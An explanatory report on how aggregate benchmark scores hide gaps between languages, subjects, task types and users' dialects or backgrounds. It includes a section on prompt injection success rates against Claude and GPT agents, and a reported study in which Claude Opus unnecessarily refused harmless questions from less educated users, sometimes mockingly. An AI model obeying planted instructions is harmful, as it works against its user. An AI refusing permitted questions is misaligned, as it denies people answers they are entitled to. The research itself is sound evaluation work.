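Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, correct for this with an equation much like the one in DEPART. They estimate a "performance potential" for each language and test, which is the score they would expect from an average model:

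performance potential = baseline + language effect + test effect

performance realisation ratio = model's actual score / performance potential

In the example, the potential is 60% for Language A on the easy test and 40% for Language B on the hard one. A model that scores 66% and 36% on these tests has ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, so it does better than average in Language A and worse than average in Language B.

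Hu and colleagues applied the method to 1,364 published scores from 2023 for 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Haitian Creole appeared in only one dataset, XCOPA, a test of common sense on which the models scored high. It ranked among the top ten languages by raw average but fell to 34th after the adjustment.

Relative to its average, GPT-4's ratio varied more between languages and tests than the ratios of two older and weaker models, mBERT and mT5-Base. A developer can therefore raise a model's average without making its results more even, so a buyer who wants both has to check the variation as well as the average.

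The method assumes that a language lowers every model's score by the same number of points on every test. The DEPART results suggest this is only roughly true, since some models did unexpectedly well or badly in particular languages. Predicting the missing scores question by question, as Lior and colleagues did, relaxes the assumption but needs far more detailed data.

A more serious limitation is that the ratio compares a model only with other models. If the average model scores 30% in Yoruba, a model that also scores 30% has a ratio of 1, the same as an average model in English. Hu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they define fairness as letting each language reach the level that is realistic with current resources, rather than as equal scores. That is a reasonable way to compare developers, but a person asking a medical question in Yoruba needs to know the model's actual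 score.

Other measures of disparity have a similar flaw. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all languages have the same score, however low. Suppose one model scores 90% and 50% in two languages and another scores 30% in both. Their Gini coefficients are 0.14 and 0, so the second model looks fairer, although it is worse in both languages. Sen welfare, which is the average score multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, ranks the models more sensibly, giving 60% for the first and 30% for the second.

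### Whether the gap is closing

Hu and colleagues found that average performance rose and the differences between languages shrank from text-davinci-003 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4. The last of these models came out in 2023. The DEPART study covers newer models but tested each at a single point in time, so it can't show a trend.

Neither study shows whether the gap was still closing in late 2026, or for which languages. Current commercial models haven't eliminated it everywhere. ISD's June 2026 election audit found a clear gap even in Spanish, one of the best-resourced languages.

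To measure a trend, a researcher would need to give successive models the same test and report each language's score separately. An average over many languages, such as the 42-language one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, can rise even when scores in some of those languages don't improve.

Even separate scores can mislead about progress when the English score is close to the maximum. GPT-4 scored 99.6% in English on XCOPA, so any later improvement in another language had to narrow the gap on that test. A harder test might still show a wide gap.

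A gap can also narrow or widen depending on whether one compares correct answers or errors. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 95% in English and from 60% to 85% in Swahili. The gap in accuracy has halved, from 20 points to 10. But Swahili speakers used to get twice as many wrong answers as English speakers and now get three times as many, even though both groups get fewer than before.

### Evenness across subjects

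A model's scores in two languages can differ because the tests cover different subjects. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, more than half of the questions in the English MMLU are about the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of those in KMMLU, its Korean counterpart, are about science, technology, engineering and maths. A model that is better at history than at engineering could score lower on the Korean test even if its Korean were perfect.

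Within one language, the average can hide a weak subject in the same way as it hides a weak language. *The Flaw of Averages* proposes a measure called HARMONY for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. Let *a*ᵢ be the model's accuracy in subject *i*, *w*ᵢ that subject's share of the questions, *k* the number of subjects and μ the overall accuracy. The calculation has three steps:

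*K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − μ) / *b*)²)

*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*K*ᵢ / (*w*₁*K*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*K*ₖ)

HARMONY = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

*K*ᵢ is 1 for a subject in which the model's accuracy equals its overall accuracy, and shrinks towards 0 as the difference between the two grows. The second step turns these values into shares that add up to 1. The third calculates the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. HARMONY is 1 when the shares are equal and approaches 0 when one subject has nearly the whole share.

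The value of *b* determines what distance from the average counts as far. To set it, the researchers find the median accuracy, take the median distance of the subjects' accuracies from that median, and multiply this distance by 1.4826. If the result is less than 0.02, they use 0.02.

Here are two invented models that both average 75% over four subjects of equal size:

| Subject | Model A: accuracy | *K* | *p* | Model B: accuracy | *K* | *p* |
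|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 78% | 0.36 | 14% | 95% | 0.04 | 3% |
| Medicine | 76% | 0.89 | 36% | 85% | 0.45 | 34% |
| History | 74% | 0.89 | 36% | 80% | 0.82 | 63% |
| Maths | 72% | 0.36 | 14% | 40% | 0.00005 | 0% |

For Model A, the median accuracy is 75% and the distances from it are 3, 1, 1 and 3 points, with a median of 2. So *b* is 1.4826 × 0.02, or 0.0297. For Model B, the median distance is 7.5 points and *b* is 0.1112. The entropies are 1.293 and 0.766, and dividing them by log 4 (1.386) gives a HARMONY of 0.93 for Model A and 0.55 for Model B. Model B's lower HARMONY indicates that 75% describes its performance poorly.

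Because *b* grows with the spread of the scores, HARMONY can be high even when the scores differ widely. Suppose Model C scores 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. It also averages 75%, but its scores are spread five times as widely as Model A's. Its *b* is also five times as large, so every *K* is the same as before and HARMONY is again 0.93. HARMONY depends more on the pattern of the scores than on their range, which the paper presents as a deliberate difference from measures such as variance. A reader who cares about the worst subject therefore also needs to see the lowest score.

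A low HARMONY value can also come from the test rather than the model. If 90% of the questions are on one subject and 10% on another, HARMONY is only 0.47 even when the model is equally accurate on both.

### Results on 19 benchmarks

The researchers calculated HARMONY for 36 open models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, software sorted the questions into 2 to 20 groups based on how similar the model's predictions were, rather than by ready-made subjects. This can reveal weaknesses that a list of school subjects would miss, but two models can have different groups on the same benchmark. Fixed groups based on the meaning of the questions gave similar overall results.

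HARMONY varied substantially between benchmarks. It also tended to vary more between models on benchmarks where its average was low (a correlation of −0.785), so a benchmark that summarises one model poorly may summarise another quite well.

To find out whether low HARMONY values matter, the team removed questions that were very similar to others and recalculated the accuracy. Scores stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. A model's apparent competence in medicine therefore depended partly on how many near-duplicates the test contained.

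This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the team removed more questions from the benchmarks with low HARMONY. The paper's formula removes about 7% of the questions from a benchmark with a HARMONY of 0.9 and about 24% from one with a HARMONY of 0.5. Removing more questions usually changes a score more. The paper examines the effect of the removal rate separately, but removing the same share from every benchmark would have made the main comparison cleaner.

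Larger models didn't consistently have more even scores. HARMONY rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families. In two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY dipped early in pretraining and then rose steadily, while average accuracy changed only slightly.

### Similar averages, different profiles

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions, each labelled by subject, skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. By these labels, 65.1% of the English questions fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. For example, ToolBench, a test of using software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball teams.

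The researchers ran 15 open models on about 33,000 of the English questions and compared pairs of models whose overall accuracy was within 5 percentage points. For each pair they calculated a profile gap, which is the average difference between the two models across categories, regardless of which is ahead. For the invented Models A and B above, the differences are 17, 9, 6 and 32 points, so the profile gap is 16 points even though the overall gap is zero.

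| Measure | Median for pairs with similar averages |
|---|---|
| Overall gap | 1.24 points |
| Profile gap by subject | 4.70 points |
| Profile gap by skill | 5.02 points |
| Profile gap by cultural focus | 4.49 points |

A profile gap can't be negative, so chance alone would produce a small one even between identical models. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the gap by skill, because there are only three skills and thousands of questions. The labeling software agreed with the reference labels 87% of the time for subject and 97% for skill. Errors in the subject labels would mix the categories and tend to make real differences look smaller.

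The differences were large enough to change which model looks better. The order of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions on art and sports. The typical model's best and worst ranks by subject were 5 places apart, out of 15. The overall ranking is therefore a weak basis for choosing a model for a single use, such as a museum guide.

### Prompt injection in coding, tool use and computer use

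Averages over kinds of task can hide larger differences than these. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in an email or web page, hoping that an AI agent will obey them instead of its user. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) publishes results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October 2026. The benchmark comes from the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the UK and the US, and the score is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

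| Kind of task | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Coding | 0.2% |
| Tool use | 4.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.4% |
| Overall | 7.1% |

The plain average of the three parts is 9.5%, so the overall figure must use unequal weights, which Anthropic doesn't state in its summary. If these three kinds of task make up the whole benchmark, screen tasks have between 15% of the weight (if all the others are tool use) and 29% (if all the others are coding). A company that uses the model mainly to operate a computer faces a risk more than three times the headline figure. Anthropic lists browser use among the jobs it built Haiku 5.5 for, so such companies may not be rare.

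The missing weights also affect comparisons with other developers' models. Anthropic's chart includes Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, which were not tested on the screen tasks, so their totals leave out the part on which Haiku did worst. The comparable total for Haiku, without the screen tasks, would be between 0.2% and 4.0%.

The same pattern appeared in Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and larger model from February 2026. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, so Haiku's figures for 15 attempts aren't comparable with a rate for one.

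Computer use isn't always the weakest kind of task. In a second test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and 19% on computer use. Against Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts on either. Developers therefore can't assume that the weakest kind of task will be the same for another model or another set of attacks.

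Failure rates also depend on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. An equal mix of the two would give an average of about 1.9%, which is far above the first rate and about half the second.

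### Success rates on research tasks

Agents' capability scores also vary by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the last figure as a 75% failure rate.

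It is unclear whether the 46% is an overall rate that includes the other two figures. It covers tasks of a certain length, and the other two are part of it only if they have the same limit. Monitoring, for example, may include many quick checks, which would raise its success rate without affecting the 46%.

Even if all three figures cover tasks of the same length, readers can't check the overall rate without knowing how many tasks of each kind there were. If monitoring and serving code were the only kinds, monitoring would have to make up 39% of the tasks to produce an overall rate of 46%. If the total also includes other kinds of research task, many mixtures would give that rate.

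The overall rate can also shift over time because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Suppose monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, while the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other tasks. The overall rate would rise from 36% to 47%, even though the agents had not improved at either kind of work.

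## Experiments that vary the user's dialect or background

Language, subject and kind of task are usually visible in a request. But two people can ask a model for the same thing in the same language and get different answers because one of them writes in a dialect, misspells words or mentions having left school early.

### How paired requests isolate the effect of the user

To test for this, researchers keep the content of a request fixed and change only the dialect, the spelling or what users say about themselves. They send both versions to the same model and average the differences between the two scores:

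effect = (1/*N*) × [(changed₁ − original₁) + … + (changed*ₙ* − original*ₙ*)]

where *N* is the number of requests.

As with translated requests, keeping the content fixed removes the differences in what people ask that would distort a comparison of real groups. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, whoever asks. If 75% of one group's questions are easy and 25% of another's are, the model will score 82.5% for the first group and 67.5% for the second. A paired test, which uses the same questions for both groups, would correctly show no gap.

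The design's main weakness is that researchers have to invent one of the two versions. Software that inserts dialect grammar may produce sentences nobody would write, and a made-up persona may be a caricature. Rewording can also accidentally change the meaning. As with translated requests, researchers should also send the original twice to see how often the answer changes by chance.

These experiments test for three harms. A model may give someone a wrong answer, refuse a harmless question that it would answer for others, or judge a person unfavourably because of how they write. Biased judgments can hurt people who never use the model, such as job applicants whose letters an employer feeds into it.

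### Judgments about speakers of African American English

The best-known study of biased judgments, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), compared African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with standard American English. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

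The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard English. The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to adjectives as the next word. They also used unpaired tweets, because speakers of different dialects tend to discuss different topics, and pairing removes any effect of topic.

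The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When asked directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of standard English users. These rates combine results from GPT-4 with those from old, small models, and results from paired tweets with those from unpaired ones, so the exact gaps mean little. The direction is more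 reliable, because every model convicted African American English users more often, and every model except T5 sentenced them to death more often.

Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. A developer who tracked only comprehension would have seen steady improvement.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, using the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers measured the gap for each trait by Cohen's *d*:

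*d* = average difference between the paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they still favoured standard English, but most effects were small to moderate, ranging from below 0.2 for determination to between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation. When the models saw both tweets side by side, as they might when ranking job candidates, most gaps grew. DeepSeek-V3's average *d* rose by about 52%. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show this increase.

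The largest effects were on articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which describe the writing at least as much as the writer. If a model rates a slangy tweet as less sophisticated than a formal one, the rating may reflect only the tweet's style. Style doesn't explain the job and verdict results in the earlier study.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side comparisons, this label increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Hofmann and colleagues had earlier gotten positive adjectives when they asked models openly about African Americans, but they named a racial group rather than a dialect. The results seem to conflict, possibly because models have learned to describe African Americans positively but are still biased against African American English.

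### Wrong answers and refusals for less educated or less fluent users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question and varied the user's education, fluency in English and country.

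On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drop was not statistically significant.

Only Claude refused more often:

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated foreign users |
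|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

These refusals were unnecessary, since the questions were harmless and Claude answered them correctly for other users. In one refusal, Claude said that a question seemed to lie outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of them.

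A user's country alone often made no difference. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant gaps for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Claude did worse for the Iranian users than it did with no biography, but better for the Chinese users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies caricature people, which may exaggerate the results. Few users describe their background before asking a science question. However, some chatbots now remember personal details between conversations, so a model may have similar information without the user repeating it.

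In a later study, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied only the user's writing and included no biographies. They took real Chinese requests that people had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency. They then tested 34 open models on 5,000 of the translations. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But answer quality, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

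Not all of this is an effect of fluency. One of the five aspects was "content", and for its lowest level the researchers asked for vague ideas that showed little grasp of the topic. A vague request usually gets a worse answer whoever sends it. The result for spelling and punctuation is more convincing because it doesn't have this problem and was among the larger effects. Surprisingly, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers in a second analysis that matched requests by meaning. The researchers didn't count refusals, so their results don't show whether the gap in Claude's refusals has persisted in newer models.

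### Typing style, tone and medical advice

Small differences in writing can also change advice about whether to see a doctor. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited about 200 patient messages in nine ways for *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They changed or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or colourful, and added exclamation marks, typos, extra spaces, or all lower-case or upper-case letters. They chose cases where gender was medically irrelevant. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then gave advice on each version.

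The researchers compared the answers to each edited message with the answers they got by sending the original again. On average, an edit changed the advice about managing the problem at home in an extra 7.3% of cases. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.9%. Among cases with a doctor's answer to compare against, the edit led a model to wrongly suggest self-management in an extra 4.1%. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to stay at home, but in the paper that range refers to changes in either direction.

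Overall accuracy stayed about the same, because a fall in one kind of error can offset a rise in the other. Suppose a model advises 100 patients and makes 10 mistakes, five of which send home someone who needs care and five of which call in someone who doesn't. If extra typos change the split to nine and one, accuracy is still 90%, but almost twice as many sick people stay at home.

Women fared worse than men under some edits. When the researchers added extra spaces to the messages, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. One weakness of the study is that the researchers used Llama 3 8B, one of the models they were testing, to rewrite the messages for four of the edits and to label the advice.

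In a follow-up, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested five newer models and also collected judgments from ten physicians. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view in 91.7% of the original cases, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians, but its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the tone was colourful. To exclude edits that had changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same:

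| Who gave the advice | Average change in accuracy after an edit |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 points |

The physicians' stability in this table is partly circular, because the researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians as a group hadn't changed their minds. The differences between models are more informative. A buyer who compared only accuracy on the original messages would have ranked MedGemma last, although it was the most stable model.

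The typical error also differed between the two studies. The edits in the first often led models to recommend too little care, whereas most models in the second recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. The evidence that style affects medical advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to too much or too little care. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that models were more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style.

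### Accuracy in dialects of English

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a question's dialect affects how often Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini answer correctly. They used software to rewrite three sets of multiple-choice questions using grammar rules from six English dialects. One rule turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying".

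GPT-4o mini had these results on MMLU, on which it scored 71.5% in standard English:

| Dialect | Accuracy | Share of correct answers in standard English that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Southern | 69.8% | 7.6% |
| African American | 69.2% | 7.7% |
| Indian | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Appalachian | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| Singaporean | 68.7% | 11.2% |
| Chicano | 65.4% | 4.8% |

Chicano English has both the lowest accuracy and the smallest share of lost answers because the software could apply Chicano rules to only 6,772 questions, while the score for standard English covers 11,672. On the 6,772 questions, the model scored 65.4% in Chicano English and kept 95.2% of the answers it got right in standard English. Its standard English score on those questions therefore can't have been above 65.4 / 0.952, or 68.7%, so the drop due to dialect is at most 3.3 points, rather than the 6.1-point gap in the table.

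The last column, by contrast, can be high even when dialect makes no difference, because it ignores changes in the other direction, as Migone's conditional unsafe rate does. This makes the paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 20%, misleading. It comes from Gemma 2B, which lost 21.6% of its correct MMLU answers in Singaporean English even though its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties. Guessing would score 25%, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky.

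Most of the reliable differences in this study are a few points, and some are close to zero. On the science questions, GPT-4o mini lost at most 1.6 points.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports larger drops for questions in African American English, averaging 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. The way researchers produce the dialect probably matters. Pan and colleagues cite evidence from ReDial that models lose more accuracy on African American English written by people than on text from the rewriting software. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes ReDial as a set of over 1,200 matched reasoning questions.

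Software can also exaggerate a dialect. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that dialect made email-handling AI agents perform worse on all three of its benchmarks, but it deliberately tested a worst case, applying each dialect's features as densely as anyone has recorded.

### Accuracy in dialects of Arabic

Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing but use regional dialects in everyday life. For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had people translate 3,135 exam questions into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. They tested 19 open models with up to 13 billion parameters and found lower accuracy in the dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic. Machine translation errors do not explain the gap, because people translated every question.

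Models can also treat varieties of a single dialect differently. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compares Cairene, the prestigious Arabic of Cairo, with Sa'idi, Egypt's second most widely spoken dialect. Four of the five models tested assigned the highest probability to a Cairene version of a sentence around 80% of the time, even though the surrounding words came from Sa'idi speech.

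This preference had little effect on exam scores. With one grammatical feature changed per question, accuracy ranged from 1.7 points lower to 0.1 points higher in Sa'idi than in Cairene, depending on the model and the test. With two or more features changed, accuracy was 0.8 to 3.9 points lower in Sa'idi.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, the team counted correct answers lost when switching dialects in either direction. On one test, the model NileChat-4B lost 29.6% of its correct Cairene answers when the question switched to Sa'idi, and 27.9% of its correct Sa'idi answers when the question switched to Cairene. Its overall accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between the two dialects, so its answers are mostly unstable across dialects rather than much worse in Sa'idi.

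McNemar's test separates the two by comparing the number of answers that changed in each direction:

χ² = (*lost* − *gained*)² / (*lost* + *gained*)

If a model loses 60 correct answers and gains 40, the result is 20² / 100 = 4, just above the usual threshold of 3.84 for statistical significance. If it loses 52 and gains 48, the same number of answers change, but the result is 0.16. By this test, Jais 2 8B did significantly worse in Sa'idi in most conditions, while many of the differences for NileChat and Llama 3.1 8B were not significant.

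Stronger models may have smaller gaps. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), an LLM judge gave GPT-5 overall scores from 4.43 (Sudan) to 4.81 (Syria) out of 5 across the dialects of 11 countries. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a gap, and the LLM judge may understand some dialects better than others.

### Disability and age

*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) found that models' answers contained less technical content when a user mentioned a disability, especially in physics, mathematics and art. Such an answer can be accurate and polite but still omit the equations that a blind physics student needs. The reduction was larger when the user had mentioned the disability earlier in the conversation than directly before the question.

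By contrast, *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that disability had little effect on how often models gave a definite answer. Microsoft's Phi 4 gave one 15% of the time when the prompt mentioned no disability, and 13% of the time on average when it did. This is compatible with the finding that models give some people simpler answers, because a model can do that while answering everyone equally often.

*AccessEval* (2025) reports much larger effects, including a drop of over 42% in response quality for questions that mention mobility impairments. But a disability can change what a good answer is. Someone who uses a wheelchair needs different advice about exercise, so part of the drop may come from harder questions.

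Evidence about age is weaker. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) found lower-quality responses when a model played an old person talking to a young one. This tests how the model portrays old people, which may differ from how it responds to an older user.

### Why group membership is hard to observe

To report accuracy by dialect, a developer would first have to decide what counts as a dialect. Eida and colleagues count more than 26 Arabic dialects and hundreds of sub-dialects, and Egyptian Arabic alone has five main groups. The boundaries between them are blurred. Altakrori and colleagues measured the overlap between dialects by dividing the number of words that two versions of the test share by the number that appear in either. The overlap with Modern Standard Arabic was 0.70 for Saudi Arabic and 0.41 for Moroccan. An earlier study based on travel phrases had placed Saudi Arabic much further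 from the standard, so the distance depends on the topic. Some of the Emirati translations contained Saudi words and needed revision.

English dialects share features too. Pan and colleagues found 20 grammar rules that significantly lowered accuracy for every model they tested, and nine of these rules belong to more than one dialect. A single sentence is therefore often not enough to identify the writer's dialect. People also change how they write depending on the reader, and Eida and colleagues point out that speakers of low-prestige dialects may avoid using them online. For these reasons, *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) treats dialect labels as annotations on text, not as fixed identities.

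Even with clear definitions, a developer usually sees only text. Most users never state their education, disability or first language, and many would object if a company asked. Software could guess a user's group, but wrong guesses shrink the gap that the developer measures. If the model's accuracy depends only on a user's true group,

measured gap = true gap × (share of true members among users the software flags − share among the rest)

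Suppose 5% of users write in a dialect, and a model's accuracy is 70% for them and 90% for everyone else. Software meant to detect the dialect flags 80% of the dialect users and 5% of the others. Of the flagged users, 46% write in the dialect, compared with 1% of the rest. The measured accuracy gap between flagged and unflagged users is therefore about 9 points instead of 20, even though the software classifies 94% of users correctly.

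A model can also treat people differently based on unprompted guesses about them. Gourabathina and colleagues removed gender markers from patient messages and had each model guess the patient's gender. Under several edits to the messages, the quality of the advice differed between patients the model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. Answers may therefore depend on the group the model perceives, which user profiles don't record.

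Paired tests don't require researchers to identify real users, because the researchers know what they changed in each request. But the tests can't show how many people a gap affects, and they reveal gaps only for the dialects and backgrounds that researchers thought to include.

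## What researchers measure and what developers publish

A gap can stay hidden because nobody tests the group concerned or because the people who test it publish only an average. Two reviews have counted which languages and dialects safety researchers study. Developers' reports show whether a company that has tested a model in seven languages publishes a score for each or only one overall score.

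### Safety papers by language

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. (Yong also led the 2023 experiment on GPT-4.) The papers came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society for research on language processing, and all had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. After reading them, the team discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety, leaving roughly 210.

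English-only papers outnumbered multilingual and non-English ones by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. Smaller languages were mostly studied alongside many others. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room for anything specific to Afrikaans. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% did not name the language they studied, while all the multilingual and non-English papers did.

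The growth in the difference from 5 to 83 is limited evidence because the whole field grew. If 2020 had six English-only papers and one other, and 2024 had 110 and 27, the difference would rise from 5 to 83 while the share of other papers also rose, from 14% to 20%. The keyword search would also miss a paper on toxic language whose abstract doesn't use the word "safety". The review left out the big machine learning conferences, which Yong and colleagues believe are less linguistically diverse, so the imbalance across all research may be larger.

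A count of papers measures researchers' attention. It can't show whether models are less safe in Afrikaans than in English, and it gives a study of 79 languages the same weight as a study of two.

The team also found published system reports for 24 of the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Twenty of these models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming. Some of the other developers may have done such work without describing it.

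### Adding the worst language to a table of averages

Yong and colleagues also showed what a published average can leave out. They took the harmless response rates of four older models from the XSafety study by Wang and colleagues and added each model's lowest score:

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6% | 62.6% | Bengali |
| PaLM 2 | 82.2% | 70.1% | Japanese |
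| Llama 2 | 77.5% | 63.5% | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3% | 18.4% | Bengali |

ChatGPT has the highest average, but PaLM 2 has the highest minimum score. Vicuna is the paper's main cautionary example. The paper describes Vicuna's average as high, although it is the lowest of the four. Its English score of 94.0% would have misled someone who planned to use it in Bengali.

The table also shows that a developer can improve a model's worst-case score by not testing its worst language. Llama 2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so its average and minimum cover eight languages instead of ten. On those eight languages, ChatGPT's lowest score would be 79.0%, and it would beat PaLM 2 on both measures.

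### What 27 safety benchmarks cover

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. It scores each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine features, such as whether native speakers wrote the questions.

| Feature | Safety benchmarks, out of 27 |
|---|---|
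| Focus mainly on low-resource languages | 7 |
| Cover only the standard variety of each language | 18 |
| Treat dialect or code-switching (mixing languages in one message) as a central condition | 3 |
| Systematically measure over-refusal | 5 |
| Report use in a real production setting | 1 |

Results from some of these benchmarks suggest that the neglected features matter. In one, mixing several languages within a sentence (code-switching) raised the success rate of attacks by 46.7% over English alone. In the same study, filters that block text a model rates as statistically unusual rejected 87.1% of harmless requests in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless code-switched requests.

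Coverage is thin partly because of the money and work needed to build multilingual benchmarks. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt the prompts for one benchmark in 28 languages, and building another, in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions.

Mustafa and Wu list several recurring problems, including aggregate scores that hide differences between languages. Their own ratings of 27 safety benchmarks don't support this very well. Nineteen got full marks for reporting results by language, and the seven that got zero each cover a single language, so they had nothing to break down. In this sample, at least, researchers who build multilingual safety tests usually publish separate results for each language, but a model's launch announcement may still give only the average.

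Nine of the ten general benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that collecting data from native speakers is more established in tests of ability than in tests of safety. But they included the ten partly as examples of good method, so the ten are unlikely to be typical of ability benchmarks.

The scores also involve a lot of judgment. When the second author independently rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors agreed exactly on 51% of the scores. For dialect and code-switching, agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The authors then tightened the definitions and revised the scores, which should have helped, but the figure of 18 is still best read as "most" rather than an exact count.

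### Claude Mythos Preview by language and by policy area

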